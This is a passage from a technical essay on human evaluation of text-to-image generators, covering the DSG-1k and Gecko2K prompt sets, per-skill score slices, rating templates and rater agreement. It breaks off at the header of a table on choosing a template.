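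Scores for the small categories are less reliable than Cho and colleagues suggest when they call the distribution balanced and consider the categories large enough to analyse separately. Shape has 88 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either side, even if every question is independent. This is hardly better than TIFA, which has 69 shape questions. For counting, the margin at the same score is about 7 points.

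The suite includes about 74,000 human judgements. Three generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in-house versions of Google's Imagen and Muse) each produced one image per prompt, for a total of 3,180 images. Three people judged each question about each image, first deciding whether the question was valid and then, if it was, answering "yes" or "no". Wiles and colleagues later used people's answers to DSG questions as one of their four ways of rating images for Gecko.

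The categories have remained in use longer than the three generators. According to *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*, DPG-Bench reports scores for the same four types plus "other". *Leveraging Panoptic Scene Graph for Evaluating Fine-Grained Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) counts the categories in its own benchmark as DSG does, with five broad categories and 14 finer ones.

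### Two scores for counting

A developer can group DSG-1k results by question category or by the dataset each prompt came from, and either grouping gives a score for counting. The category score covers the 190 questions about number, whichever dataset their prompts came from. The source score covers every question about the 100 CountBench captions, including questions that aren't about number.

One of those captions is "The view of the nine leftmost moai at Ahu Tongariki on Easter Island". Moai are giant stone statues, and Ahu Tongariki is a platform with a row of them. The table below gives a manual breakdown of the caption, leaving out "leftmost", which a rater could hardly check. It compares two imaginary images, one with seven statues in the right place and one with nine in a car park.

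| Question | Category | Seven moai on the platform | Nine moai in a car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there moai? | entity | yes | yes |
| Are there nine moai? | attribute: count | no | yes |
| Is this Ahu Tongariki? | entity | yes | no |
| Are the moai at Ahu Tongariki? | relation: spatial | yes | no |
| Is this Easter Island? | entity | yes | no |
| **Score in the counting source slice** | | **80%** | **40%** |
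| **Score in the counting category slice** | | **0%** | **100%** |

If tuning changed the generator's output from the first image to the second, the source score for this prompt would fall by 40 points, while the category score would rise from 0 to 100. Only the category score shows that the number of statues is now correct. A developer who saw only the source score would conclude that tuning had damaged counting, when it had damaged the setting.

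The real results show the same pattern, but only weakly. In the human answers, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest counting score of the three generators by source (48.0%) and the lowest by category (44.9%). The generators were less than five points apart on either measure, so noise alone could have caused the reversal.

Source slices are also hard to compare with each other. *What makes a good metric?* (2024) reports that, for COCO captions, question-based scores fell steeply as the number of questions rose, with rank correlations below -0.9 for every metric it tested. A slice of paragraphs might therefore score lower than a slice of short captions because its prompts contain more to get wrong, regardless of the skills involved. Comparing two versions of a generator on the same slice avoids this problem, because both are scored on the same questions.

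Source slices are still useful for testing how well a generator performs on a style of prompt. If a company's customers write long strings of style words, the real-users slice resembles their requests more closely than any category does. But a drop in the slice's score can't show which skill is at fault.

Zhao and colleagues similarly argue against scoring categories of prompts, because a complex prompt involves several abilities and a score for the whole prompt is hard to interpret. They instead label each of roughly 94,500 English questions, using 21 categories, and average the scores for valid questions within each category. Their suite has more than ten times as many questions as DSG-1k, which also narrows the margins of error.

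Labelling a question by skill does not fully isolate that skill. "Are there nine moai?" is a child of "Are there moai?", so under the standard rule a generator that cannot draw moai also fails the counting question. Premise 1 then fails for a reason unrelated to counting. The developer can check for this by looking at the scores on the parent entity questions for the same prompts. If those scores did not change, a rise in the counting score is much more likely to come from better counting.

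Simpler prompts can also avoid the problem. Kajić and colleagues object that even a short CountBench caption, "Two zebras in Cape Town", tests a place as well as a number. Their simplest prompts contain only a number and a noun, such as "7 kangaroos", with both common and rare nouns. People who have not seen the prompt count the objects and type in the number instead of answering yes/no questions. The researchers did use DSG questions for the prompts about fractions and broken objects, but left irrelevant ones, such as "Is there a table?", out of the score.

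## Gecko2K: prompts written to test a named skill

Because TIFA and DSG-1k reuse existing prompts, some skills have very few questions, and many prompts test several skills at once. Wiles and colleagues tried to fix these problems in two ways in Gecko2K, the prompt set of the Gecko suite. For one half, Gecko(R), they picked a better mix of prompts from DSG-1k's source datasets. For the other half, Gecko(S), they chose the skills first and then had prompts written to test them.

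| | Gecko(R) | Gecko(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Origin | the ten datasets behind DSG-1k | mostly a language model following a specification |
| Labels | automatic tags on words | one skill and one sub-skill per prompt |
| Skills | 11 | 12 |
| Sub-skills | none | 36 |

### Picking old prompts and commissioning new ones

Cho and colleagues drew most of DSG-1k's prompts at random and left out any longer than 200 characters. To build Gecko(R), Wiles and colleagues had a language model tag the words of the prompts in the source datasets. For "a man is holding an iPhone", the tags should be an entity (the man), a named entity (the iPhone) and an action (holding). The researchers then drew 1,000 prompts, giving extra weight to those with words from rare skills, such as shape and text rendering. They also dropped the length limit, so 175 of the prompts exceed 200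 characters, and the longest has 570.

The mix improved but stayed uneven, because resampling can't add prompts that the datasets lack. For instance, few text-rendering prompts require numerals or long passages. The automatic tags also contain errors.

Resampling also keeps the prompts that test several skills at once. Wiles and colleagues point out that when a generator fails one of these, the cause could be one hard skill or the need to combine several. For example, one Gecko(R) prompt asks for a tractor about to run over a sunflower, in a field of sunflowers, with an eight-word caption. A generator that misspells the caption may be bad at writing text in general, or only when it must also draw the rest of the scene.

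Gecko(S) divides its 12 skills as follows:

| Skill | Sub-skills | Example |
|---|---|---|
| counting | simple, additive, quantifiers and negation | "Four lemurs" |
| colour | simple, composed, abstract shapes, descriptive terms, Stroop | "A pink salad" |
| shape | basic, composed, hierarchical | "A smiley face made of strawberries" |
| surface | texture, material, both | "A paper snake on the table" |
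| style | artist's style, visual medium | "A cartoon of a cat by Goya" |
| text rendering | words, numbers and symbols, fonts | "i love you" in a serif font, in grass |
| spatial relations | simple, composed | "A cat above a dog" |
| action | one to three entities, reversed actions | a penguin swimming while a dolphin dives |
| scale | single object, comparative, same size | "The mouse is the same size as the dragon" |
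| named entities | landmarks, animal characters, vehicles, products, artworks | "A BMW M3 is on the road" |
| language complexity | negation, long prompts, two kinds of paraphrase | "A belt buckle with no belt" |
| compositional language | varying numbers of objects and attributes | "3 wooden pencils and 1 plastic fly" |

A language model wrote most of these prompts, but the 19 negation prompts under language complexity came from existing image datasets, and English majors helped write the 38 long prompts.

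### From a specification to a prompt

Text rendering shows the method most clearly. It has four steps:

1. The researchers choose which properties to control. Here these are the length of the text that should appear in the image, and whether it is English or gibberish. Gibberish tests whether a generator can write words it has rarely or never seen.
2. They write a few worked examples. Each one gives a length, a language, a text that fits both, and a prompt for an image containing that text. In one example the length is 20 characters, the language is English and the text is "look at that shadow!". The prompt puts those words on a picture of a stone's shadow as an ant would see it.
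3. They give the language model these examples, followed by a new length and language. The model supplies the text and the prompt. Repeating this with other values produces as many prompts as the researchers want for each combination.
4. They check the results by hand. A prompt has to be reasonable and fluent, and its text has to have the length and language they asked for.

One generated prompt describes graffiti in bright pink paint that says "fluff floop floof!". The researchers generated more prompts than they needed and kept a subset for people to rate.

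In this method the label comes before the prompt, so no tagger has to guess it afterwards. This helps with premise 1 (that a slice tests the skill it is labelled with) but does not guarantee it. The manual check covers whether a prompt fits its specification, not whether success depends mainly on the named skill. One text-rendering prompt describes nonsense words on a creature with a clock-shaped head, standing near two more clocks that show different times. A generator that wrote the words perfectly but got the clocks wrong would receive a lower text-rendering score.

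### Counting and colour, from easy to hard

Without sub-skills, a counting slice could consist mostly of prompts for one to four objects, and a generator could do well on it even if it couldn't draw seven. Gecko(S) therefore has three kinds of counting prompt. Simple prompts pair a number from 1 to 10 with a noun, sometimes a less common one such as "seahorse". Additive prompts join several such pairs, as in "1 baobab, 2 cats and 3 dogs". The third kind uses quantifiers or negation, as in "An image with fewer dogs than cats" or a request for a vase with no flowers.

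Kajić and colleagues, including several of Gecko's creators, expanded this one skill into a suite of 1,386 prompts and tested 12 generators on it. For words such as "many" and "no", people chose the best-fitting description instead of counting. The table shows the percentage of correct images for five of the generators in 2024. The first three rows cover only the numbers 1 to 4.

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3 | Muse-B | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
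|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one number and noun | 76 | 82 | 73 | 60 | 59 |
| two numbers and nouns | 48 | 42 | 67 | 14 | 25 |
| three numbers and nouns | 52 | 41 | 57 | 18 | 18 |
| "many" of something | 98 | 90 | 62 | 85 | 48 |
| "no" instances of something | 48 | 5 | 10 | 18 | 22 |

The ranking of the models changes from row to row. Stable Diffusion 3 led Muse-B by nine points on prompts with one noun and trailed it by 25 on prompts with two. If the results were combined into a single counting score, the leading model would depend on how many prompts of each kind the suite contained.

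Even a sub-skill can be too broad. Gecko(S) puts "many" and "no" in the same sub-skill, although Stable Diffusion 3 was right 90% of the time on "many" and 5% on "no". Raters chose among three descriptions, so a generator that ignored the quantifier and drew many, few or no objects at random would be right about a third of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 scored only 5% on "no" because it nearly always drew the object it should have left out, probably because the prompt named it.

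Prompt wording also affects scores. Ten of the 12 generators did significantly better when the prompt used a number word ("two") instead of a digit ("2"), and nine did better with common nouns than with rare ones. If tuning taught a generator to read digits, its counting score would rise even if it were no better at drawing the right number of things.

The five kinds of colour prompt also run from easy to hard:

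- Simple prompts give one object one colour, such as "A grey vase".
- Composed prompts give several objects a colour each, such as "A yellow couch and a green cookie".
- Abstract prompts colour a plain shape and its background, such as "A red rectangle on a green background".
- Descriptive prompts use terms such as "pastel" or "rainbow-colored" instead of a basic colour.
- Stroop prompts ask for a colour word in letters of another colour, such as the word "yellow" in blue letters.

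The last kind is named after the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink and tend to slow down when the word spells a different colour. A generator can fail a Stroop prompt by misspelling "yellow" or by writing it in yellow instead of the requested colour. People are safer judges of these images because some automatic judges also confuse the colour a word spells with the colour of its letters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, on more than 23,000 Stroop images. CLIP identified the word 99.5% of the time and the ink colour 15.9% of the time.

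### Four generators, skill by skill

Wiles and colleagues used Gecko2K to compare four generators from 2022 to 2024: versions of Google's Imagen and Muse, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and its larger successor SDXL. People rated single images with three rating templates. They scored the match from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt the image got right, or answered DSG questions, a template known as DSG(H). The average scores on Gecko(S), converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were:

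| Generator | 1 to 5 scale | Marked words | DSG(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| SDXL | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Imagen | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| SD1.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The ranking stayed mostly the same when these scores were split by skill. SD1.5 came last in all 12 skills on all three templates. Muse came first in 9 skills on the 1 to 5 scale, 10 with marked words and 11 with DSG(H). If Muse, SDXL and Imagen had been equally good, each would have led in about four skills.

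Some of this agreement is expected, because the overall score averages results from the same prompts. But Muse could still have been far ahead on some skills and far behind on others, and it wasn't.

When the scores were split by skill, Muse led by about 0.1 with marked words on compositional language, action, scale and text rendering, and by less on the other skills. Counting and complex language had the lowest scores with the two finer templates, marked words and DSG(H), while many skills looked about equally hard on the 1 to 5 scale. With DSG(H), counting was the hardest skill for Muse, SDXL and Imagen.

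Flawed questions about negation explain a small part of the low DSG(H) scores for complex language. For "A church without a steeple", raters had to answer both "Does the church have a steeple?" and "Is the steeple missing?", and no image can earn a "yes" to both. For "A bridge with no cars on it", the raters who marked words gave all four generators' images full marks, but the same images scored between 0.5 and 0.67 with DSG(H). Negation accounts for about 11% of the language-complexity prompts, so halving the marks on all the negation prompts would lower the score for the skill by only five or six points.

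Within colour, the composed and Stroop prompts were clearly harder than the rest for all four generators. A composed prompt also requires the generator to put each colour on the right object, and a Stroop prompt also requires it to write words. A lower colour score after tuning could therefore mean that the generator has become worse at writing, and the sub-skill scores would help a developer detect this.

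GenEval, a different benchmark, shows the same gap between one coloured object and two. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists SDXL's GenEval score as 0.85 when the prompt gave a colour to one object, but only 0.23 when it gave different colours to two. The newer Qwen-Image scored 0.88 and 0.77, so most of the gap has closed. Counting has also improved, from 0.39 for SDXL to 0.89 for Qwen-Image. Wiles and colleagues' order of difficulty describes the generators of its time, and a developer would need to measure it again for a current one.

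The sub-skill scores are also imprecise. The 36 sub-skills share about 1,000 prompts, an average of about 28 each. DSG(H) scores for single images on Gecko(S) had a standard deviation between 0.21 and 0.27, depending on the generator. If the spread within a sub-skill is similar, an average over 28 prompts has a 95% margin of error of 8 to 10 points either side, so a single five-point gap on one sub-skill would be weak evidence of a real difference. For a whole skill, with about 83 prompts, the margin is 5 or 6 points. The colour result is more convincing than these margins suggest, because the same two sub-skills were hard for all four generators.

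### Telling generators apart with Gecko and with TIFA160

To test how well the prompt sets distinguish between models, Wiles and colleagues also had people rate the four generators on TIFA160, using the same three templates. With six pairs of generators and three templates, each prompt set allows 18 comparisons. For the Gecko sets, the researchers used only the prompts on which raters had agreed reasonably well. They counted a difference as real if it passed a strict significance test (p < 0.001).

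| Prompt set | Prompts | Significant differences, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| TIFA160 | 160 | 9 |
| Gecko(R), agreed prompts | 531 | 12 |
| Gecko(S), agreed prompts | 725 | 15 |
| both halves, agreed prompts | 1,256 | 14 |

Muse ranked above Imagen on Gecko(S) with all three templates, but the two models did not differ significantly on TIFA160 with any of them.

The number of prompts could explain much of this. Random error in an average is about twice as large with 160 prompts as with 725, so TIFA160 would separate fewer pairs even if its prompts were just as good. Removing the prompts that raters disagreed about gave the Gecko sets a further advantage. To show that prompts written for a skill work better individually, the researchers would have had to compare prompt sets of equal size.

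Finding more significant differences between models also doesn't help if the templates disagree about which model is better. On the agreed Gecko(R) prompts, Imagen was significantly better than SDXL with DSG(H) but significantly worse with the other two templates, and the same happened with Imagen and SD1.5. TIFA160 and Gecko(S) had no such conflicts. The better evidence for Gecko(S) is therefore that it often showed significant differences and the templates did not contradict each other on them.

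The ranking of models depended more on which half of Gecko2K was used than on which skill was tested. On the full Gecko(R) set, SDXL had the highest average on all three templates, although its lead over Muse was significant only on the 1 to 5 scale. On Gecko(S), Muse led throughout.

### When only one generator changes

Breaking the results down by skill thus added little to the ranking of these four generators. Newer comparisons of separately built models give mixed results. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored 18 generators on five dimensions, including quality, aesthetics and alignment with the prompt, and the top six ranked in the same order on all five. However, these dimensions are much broader than skills.

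In *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), Dreamina v2.0 Pro had the best overall score and ranked first on seven of 11 skills, but it ranked 19th on shape. An automatic scorer produced these results, so the low rank could reflect a weakness in the generator or in the scorer's ability to judge shapes.

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, used human raters and found larger differences between skills. They took prompts from Gecko but tagged each one with every skill it needs rather than just one. Z-Image-Turbo had the lowest average of the four generators they compared. It scored 0.18 on language complexity, while the others scored between 0.74 and 1.00, but it scored highest on following camera instructions. The comparison used only 43 prompts, so a few images could have decided the camera result, though chance is less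 likely to explain the gap in language complexity.

Slices probably matter more when a developer tunes one generator than when they compare separately built ones. Separately built generators differ in size, training data and the way they process text, and an advantage in any of these tends to help with most skills. A tuned generator shares nearly all of this with its base model. The main difference is the effect of the reward, which may improve some skills more than others. In Bhatnagar's test, for example, most of the gain was on prompts that specified a position. The Gecko ratings can't show whether slices matter more in tuning, because none of the four generators was a tuned version of another.

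An experiment on Imagen 3 comes closer. In *Dynamic Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance via Online Feedback*, Papalampidi, Wiles and colleagues (2025) changed only the generator's guidance, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image at each step. People compared the new images with those made using the default setting. One alternative, which applies guidance during only part of the process, won 46.6% of comparisons on counting prompts but only 19.6% on text-rendering prompts. The researchers argue that legible writing needs strong guidance to the end, whereas counting benefits from weaker guidance at the start.

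Results were more even when small scoring models set the guidance strength at each step, based on alignment and human preference. The new images won between 53.6% and 54.7% of comparisons on each of the four prompt sets, including those for counting and text rendering.

The experiment involved no reward tuning, and it compared separate prompt sets rather than tagged slices of one suite. Raters were asked to judge the written words on one set, the number of objects on another and overall preference on the other two, so the win rates are not strictly comparable. Still, adjusting a single setting produced a 27-point gap between counting and text rendering, much larger than any difference the choice of skill revealed between Muse and SDXL.

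## How people rate the images and how far the methods agree

The Imagen 3 experiment gave raters different instructions for different prompt sets. For Gecko, Wiles and colleagues had people rate the same images in four ways. Because the generators and prompts stay fixed, any difference between the four results comes from the rating template or the raters. The study therefore directly tests whether human ratings measure success at the skill (premise 2).

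### Four ways to rate one image

On the 1 to 5 scale, a rater sees the prompt and the image and answers "How consistent is the image with the prompt?", where 1 means inconsistent and 5 means consistent. Raters can also choose a sixth option, Unsure, if the prompt's meaning is unclear. The researchers average three people's ratings and rescale the average so that a perfect match scores 1. In their printed examples the worst possible image scores 0.2, which suggests that they divided the rating by five.

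With marked words, also called word-level rating, the rater clicks each word of the prompt that the image fails to match and double-clicks any they are unsure about. The rest count as matching. The image's score combines the marks on all the words, again averaged over three raters. Rating an image this way takes about 30 seconds longer than using the 1 to 5 scale.

With DSG(H), raters answer the yes/no questions that the DSG method generated for the prompt. They can choose from five answers, including "I do not know the answer" and "subjective", both of which the researchers count as Unsure. Raters can also mark a question Invalid if it contradicts another one.

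In a side-by-side comparison, the rater sees images from two generators for the same prompt and picks the one that matches the prompt better, or answers Unsure. The majority of three votes decides the result, and a tie counts as Unsure.

The green apple beside a black backpack from the first section, drawn for the prompt "A black apple and a green backpack", shows how the scores can differ. The ratings below are invented, but plausible:

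| Template | What three raters enter | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 scale | 3, 3 and 2 | 8 out of 15 | 0.53 |
| marked words | "black" and "green" are wrong | 5 of 7 words match | 0.71 |
| DSG(H) | "yes" to both objects, "no" to both colours | 2 of 4 questions pass | 0.50 |
| side by side | all prefer a blurred image with the right colours | 3 votes to 0 | loses |

The marked-words template gives the highest score because "a" and "and" count as matches. A developer can avoid this by scoring only the words with a given tag. In this example, the colour words score 0 out of 2 and the object words 2 out of 2, and the DSG(H) questions split the same way. The other two templates produce one judgement for the whole prompt, so a developer can only sort them by the prompt's label. That is reasonable for a Gecko(S) prompt written to test one skill, but much less so for a Gecko(R)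 prompt that tests five.

The developer also needs a rule for Unsure answers. Suppose one rater cannot tell whether the backpack is black or a very dark green, and marks "green" as Unsure. If the developer leaves the word out, that rater's score rises to 5 out of 6, or 0.83. If Unsure counts as a failure, the score stays at 0.71. Either rule is defensible, but the developer has to choose one before comparing a tuned model with its base.

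### What 40 raters agreed on

Wiles and colleagues recruited 40 people through a crowdsourcing pool. These raters spent 2,675 hours, or roughly 67 hours each, and gave about 108,000 answers. Each completed form counts as one answer, however many clicks it took. Three people rated each of about 8,000 images with each of the three single-image templates, which makes 72,000 answers. The other 36,000 are side-by-side votes, three for each of the six pairs of generators on each of about 2,000 prompts.

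The table shows the published results averaged over the generators (or over pairs of generators, for side-by-side comparisons), with the lowest and highest values in brackets. Agreement is measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Template | Agreement, Gecko(R) | Agreement, Gecko(S) | Unsure, Gecko(R) | Unsure, Gecko(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| marked words | 0.76 (0.66–0.82) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) | 30% | 22% |
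| DSG(H) | 0.66 (0.57–0.72) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 33% | 31% |
| 1 to 5 scale | 0.64 (0.36–0.78) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) | 13% | 3% |
| side by side | 0.45 (0.39–0.54) | 0.55 (0.49–0.60) | – | – |

The two finer-grained templates, marked words and DSG(H), had the highest average agreement on both halves of Gecko2K. Both had higher agreement than the 1 to 5 scale for all four generators on Gecko(S), but on Gecko(R) the 1 to 5 scale had higher agreement than either of them for SDXL's images.

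Two of the printed examples show why raters find it hard to agree on a single number. For "The raccoon holds the cat", all three raters noticed that the image was imperfect, but they gave it 2, 3 and 4. For "A giraffe stands in the field", one rater gave a 4 to an image that matched the prompt perfectly. The researchers suspect that the rater disliked the image because it was in black and white, which would be a small failure of premise 2.

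Raters can see the same error but mark different words. One prompt described some shirts and some pizzas, with more shirts than pizzas. All three raters saw that there were too few shirts, but they disagreed on which words to mark as wrong. This could make a counting slice built from word tags miss errors, because a rater who marked "shirts" but not "more" would leave the error out of the slice.

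Raters used Unsure more often with the finer templates, probably because they had more chances to. On the 1 to 5 scale, a rater who doubts one detail of an image can still give it a 4, so a low Unsure rate there doesn't mean that raters had fewer doubts.

The researchers conclude that side-by-side voting is less reliable than the finer templates for the same number of raters. The figures support this, but agreement can also be low because two images match the prompt equally well, leaving raters no better image to agree on. In *LogiStory* (2026), a study of systems that illustrate stories, thirty people rated eight systems, and alpha ranged from 0.60 for aesthetic appeal to 0.82 for whether the events followed logically. When the analysis covered only four, more varied systems, those values rose to 0.86 and 0.94. Images from a tuned generator often look much like those of its base model, so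 a developer comparing the two should expect relatively low side-by-side agreement.

Annotators may agree more when the contrast between images is clearer and the instructions are stricter. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators chose between a correct image and a more typical-looking but wrong one, and were told to ignore realism and beauty. Their agreement averaged 0.68 on weighted kappa, which also corrects for chance, but ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 across pairs of annotators.

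### The same images, different winners

The templates often disagree with each other, so good agreement within a template matters less. On Gecko(S), the rank correlation between marked words and DSG(H) averaged 0.78, but neither one's correlation with the 1 to 5 scale averaged more than 0.60. On Gecko(R), all three correlations were between 0.60 and 0.66.

Despite such correlations, the methods can disagree on individual images. For "A snake is on the elephant", Muse's image scored 1.0 with marked words, 0.8 on the 1 to 5 scale and 0.5 with DSG(H), while SDXL's scored 0.44, 0.6 and 1.0. For a prompt about a cartoon cat writing a book, one generator scored higher on the 1 to 5 scale and the other scored higher with marked words. The two tied on DSG(H) and in the side-by-side vote.

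Wiles and colleagues also tested whether the single-image scores could predict the side-by-side choice. They used only prompts on which raters had agreed fairly well, but the scores from each of the three templates still predicted only 71% or 72% of the choices correctly. Some of the misses must come from noise in the side-by-side votes, which no other template could predict. Even so, a developer can't assume that people would choose the image with the higher score.

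Averaging over a thousand prompts removes much of the noise in single images, but not all of the conflict. The results for Imagen and Muse on the full Gecko(R) set were:

| Template | Imagen | Muse | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| marked words | 0.74 | 0.84 | Muse |
| 1 to 5 scale | 0.60 | 0.61 | neither |
| DSG(H) | 0.84 | 0.83 | neither |
| side by side | – | – | Imagen |

A team that used only one template could have reported that Muse was better, that Imagen was better, or that they did not differ, depending on the template. Each result would have been based on about 3,000 answers per generator (or per pair, for the side-by-side vote) and the same strict significance test.

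The two conflicts described earlier, with SDXL and SD1.5, also involved Imagen, so the cause may lie partly in its ratings and not just in the templates. When raters marked words, 44% of the ratings for Imagen on Gecko(R) were Unsure, against 13% for SD1.5 on the same prompts. The way Unsure marks enter the score could account for some of the reversal. A developer who sees a similar gap in Unsure ratings between a tuned model and its base should look into it before interpreting the scores.

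Gecko(S) had no such conflicts, even with the side-by-side votes included. The researchers think this is because it tests skills, such as colour and shape, that are hard for generators but easy for people to check. So the choice of template matters most when the prompts are messy.

### When the template changes a skill's score

Skill scores can depend on the template too. With DSG(H), Muse's weakest skills after counting were language complexity and compositional language (prompts that combine several objects and attributes). Neither stood out as a relative weakness with the other two single-image templates. Wiles and colleagues take this as evidence that DSG(H) is better at detecting failures on complicated sentences.

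They are probably right about compositional language, and simple arithmetic is part of the reason. For the Gecko(S) prompt "A plastic couch, a cyan blueberry, and 2 plates", an image with a leather couch, an ordinary blueberry and three plates has all the objects but none of the attributes. It matches six of the nine words, for a score of 0.67, but passes only three of the six questions one would write by hand, for a score of 0.50. Marked words is less sensitive here to what the prompt tests, though it isn't wrong.

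The evidence for language complexity is weaker because of the flawed negation questions described earlier. Two of the three questions for "A church without a steeple" contradict each other about the steeple, so an image of a church passes two of the three with or without a steeple. If tuning taught the generator to leave the steeple out, the score wouldn't change.

The prompt "A bridge with no cars on it" is worse. Empty bridges scored low, as one would expect if raters answered "yes" to a question about the bridge and "no" to a question about cars. A bridge full of traffic would then score 1.0, and a generator that followed the prompt would lose half its marks. Raters could mark the steeple questions Invalid because they contradict each other, but the question about cars contradicts only the prompt.

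The fault is in the wording and is easy to fix. Eldesokey and colleagues, who generate yes/no questions in a similar way, word their example for negation as "Are there no pedestrians in the scene?", which makes "yes" the correct answer. A developer using the published DSG questions could also search the prompts for negative words and correct the expected answers by hand.

Even when no negation is involved, the questions can fail to test what the prompt describes. For "A wood carving of an owl", raters had to say whether there was an owl, whether there was a wood carving, and whether the wood carving was made of wood. An image of a live owl perched on a wood carving of a bear would pass all three, because raters didn't have to say whether the carving depicted an owl.

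### Written text needs its own method

Legible writing is the clearest case of a skill that suits one template much better than another. A yes/no question about a slogan usually covers the whole slogan, so one wrong letter can lower the score as much as gibberish does. In Cho and colleagues' 2023 results for DSG-1k, people answered "yes" to only 2% to 5% of the questions about written text, depending on the generator. A tuned model could improve from gibberish to a single misspelling without raising its score. It could also get much worse with little change in its score, because scores that low have almost no room to fall.

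The opposite can happen when the questions are too easy to satisfy. One Gecko prompt was for a fortune cookie with an 11-word fortune inside. Imagen's image scored 0.35 with marked words, 0.53 on the 1 to 5 scale and a perfect 1.0 with DSG(H). Presumably the lettering was poor, but raters could still answer "yes" to every question they considered answerable.

Eldesokey and colleagues compared three ways of rating text on images from three recent generators. The same six annotators rated images for 30 prompts with each method. In their word-level version, an annotator judges each word of the requested text and also marks any gap where the generator has inserted something extra:

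accuracy = max(0, correct words − gaps with extra text) ÷ requested words

If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" but reads "OPEN OPEN 24 HOUR", two of the three words are correct and one gap contains extra text, so the accuracy is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

| Method | Agreement (95% interval) | Images with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| one yes/no question | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | 28.8% |
| 1 to 5 scale | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 18.8% |
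| word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) | 3.9% |

Strong disagreement means the highest and lowest scores for an image were at least 40% of the scale apart, which is two points on a 1 to 5 scale. Here the yes/no question did worse than the 1 to 5 scale, the reverse of the result for DSG(H) on Gecko(S). This makes sense because "Is the text correct?" covers more than one fact. A rater has to decide whether a missing apostrophe counts, and can't record that most of the sentence was right.

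The intervals for the 1 to 5 scale and the word-by-word method overlap, so the study doesn't show which has higher agreement. The word-by-word method is still preferable for a text-rendering slice because only it shows which words failed.

### Questions that raters cannot settle

Cho and colleagues describe two kinds of question in DSG-1k that even a careful rater cannot answer just by looking at the image. Subjective questions have no agreed standard, such as whether a city is "highly detailed", a picture is elegant, or an object is "roundish". Knowledge questions depend on a standard that an ordinary rater may not know, such as whether an image is in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation studio, or whether it is "8k", a term for very high resolution.

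These questions are concentrated in certain parts of the data. Many come from real users' prompts, which are full of style words. People answered "yes" to 80% to 88% of the questions about TIFA160 prompts, but only 44% to 49% of those about real users' prompts. For the small category of style questions, the figure was 15% to 18%. The generators may well have handled these prompts badly, but a rater who has never seen a Studio Ghibli film may also say "no" to a good imitation, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

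Subjective questions are a particular problem after reward tuning. If a preference reward has made every image glossier and more intricate, raters may say "yes" more often to "Is it highly detailed?" whatever the prompt asked for. The slice's score would then rise because the images are more polished, which is the confusion between quality and faithfulness that premise 2 rules out. Reporting such questions separately would be safer.

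For knowledge questions, a better remedy is to show raters what the thing looks like. Eldesokey and colleagues tested this on 30 prompts about landmarks, artists' styles and named entities. Raters chose Unsure 63% of the time with plain yes/no questions, but only 2.5% of the time when they could see three reference images of the landmark or style beside the generated image. So most of the doubt came from missing knowledge rather than unclear images.

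The effect on agreement is less certain. Alpha rose from 0.47 (95% interval 0.25–0.68) to 0.57 (0.47–0.66) with the references, and to 0.64 (0.54–0.72) when annotators also rated the similarity on a graded scale instead of answering yes or no, but the intervals overlap heavily. People can reasonably disagree about how closely a picture should resemble a Van Gogh, even when they have one to compare it with.

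### Keeping only the prompts that raters agree on

Wiles and colleagues removed disputed prompts. For each generator and each single-image template, they measured how much each prompt's ratings varied. A prompt passed if its variance was less than half the largest variance of any prompt. To count as a "reliable prompt", it had to pass for all four generators on all three templates. They also removed cases where every rating on the 1 to 5 scale was Unsure. This left 531 prompts in Gecko(R) and 725 in Gecko(S), out of about 1,000 each.

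They checked the selection on the side-by-side votes, which they had not used to make it. Average agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.62 on the Gecko(S) prompts, but only from 0.45 to 0.47 on Gecko(R), even though almost half of the Gecko(R) prompts had been discarded. For Imagen against SDXL on Gecko(R), agreement fell slightly. Discarding those prompts removed the contradiction between Imagen and Muse, but the other two remained.

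The cost is that the discarded prompts are not a random sample. To see what raters argue about, the researchers compared the prompts with the most and the least agreement:

| | Average length, high agreement | Average length, high disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gecko(R) | 54 characters | 173 characters |
| Gecko(S) | 21 characters | 82 characters |

The prompts that raters disagreed on generally described more complex scenes than those they agreed on, and often included named entities or written text. Raters agreed on "five cats." and "a pink bottle", but disagreed on "a bottle of Irn-Bru is sitting on a shelf" (Irn-Bru is a Scottish soft drink), "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal", and a prompt about an alpaca and Chewbacca at Machu Picchu.

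This comparison covers only the extremes, but it suggests that the filter removes a much larger share of some slices than of others. If it removed half of a skill's roughly 83 Gecko(S) prompts, the margin of error on the skill's average would grow from about 5 points to about 7, given the spread of scores reported for that set. The remaining prompts would also be easier and shorter. If tuning had damaged the generator's handling of long prompts or brand names, the filter would have removed much of the evidence.

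The 12 tests are also oddly strict, because a single disputed image from SD1.5, the weakest generator, was enough to remove a prompt from comparisons among the other three.

A developer who wants to filter should settle the list of prompts before rating either version of the model, for example by using the published Gecko list, and report each slice with and without the filter. Otherwise the tuning could affect the selection, because a prompt might be kept only if the tuned model made it easy to judge. For named entities, providing reference images seems a better first step than deleting prompts, since the Irn-Bru prompt is a good test for raters who have seen the bottle.

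### Choosing a template

The choice depends on what the developer wants to learn:

| Purpose | Suitable template | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
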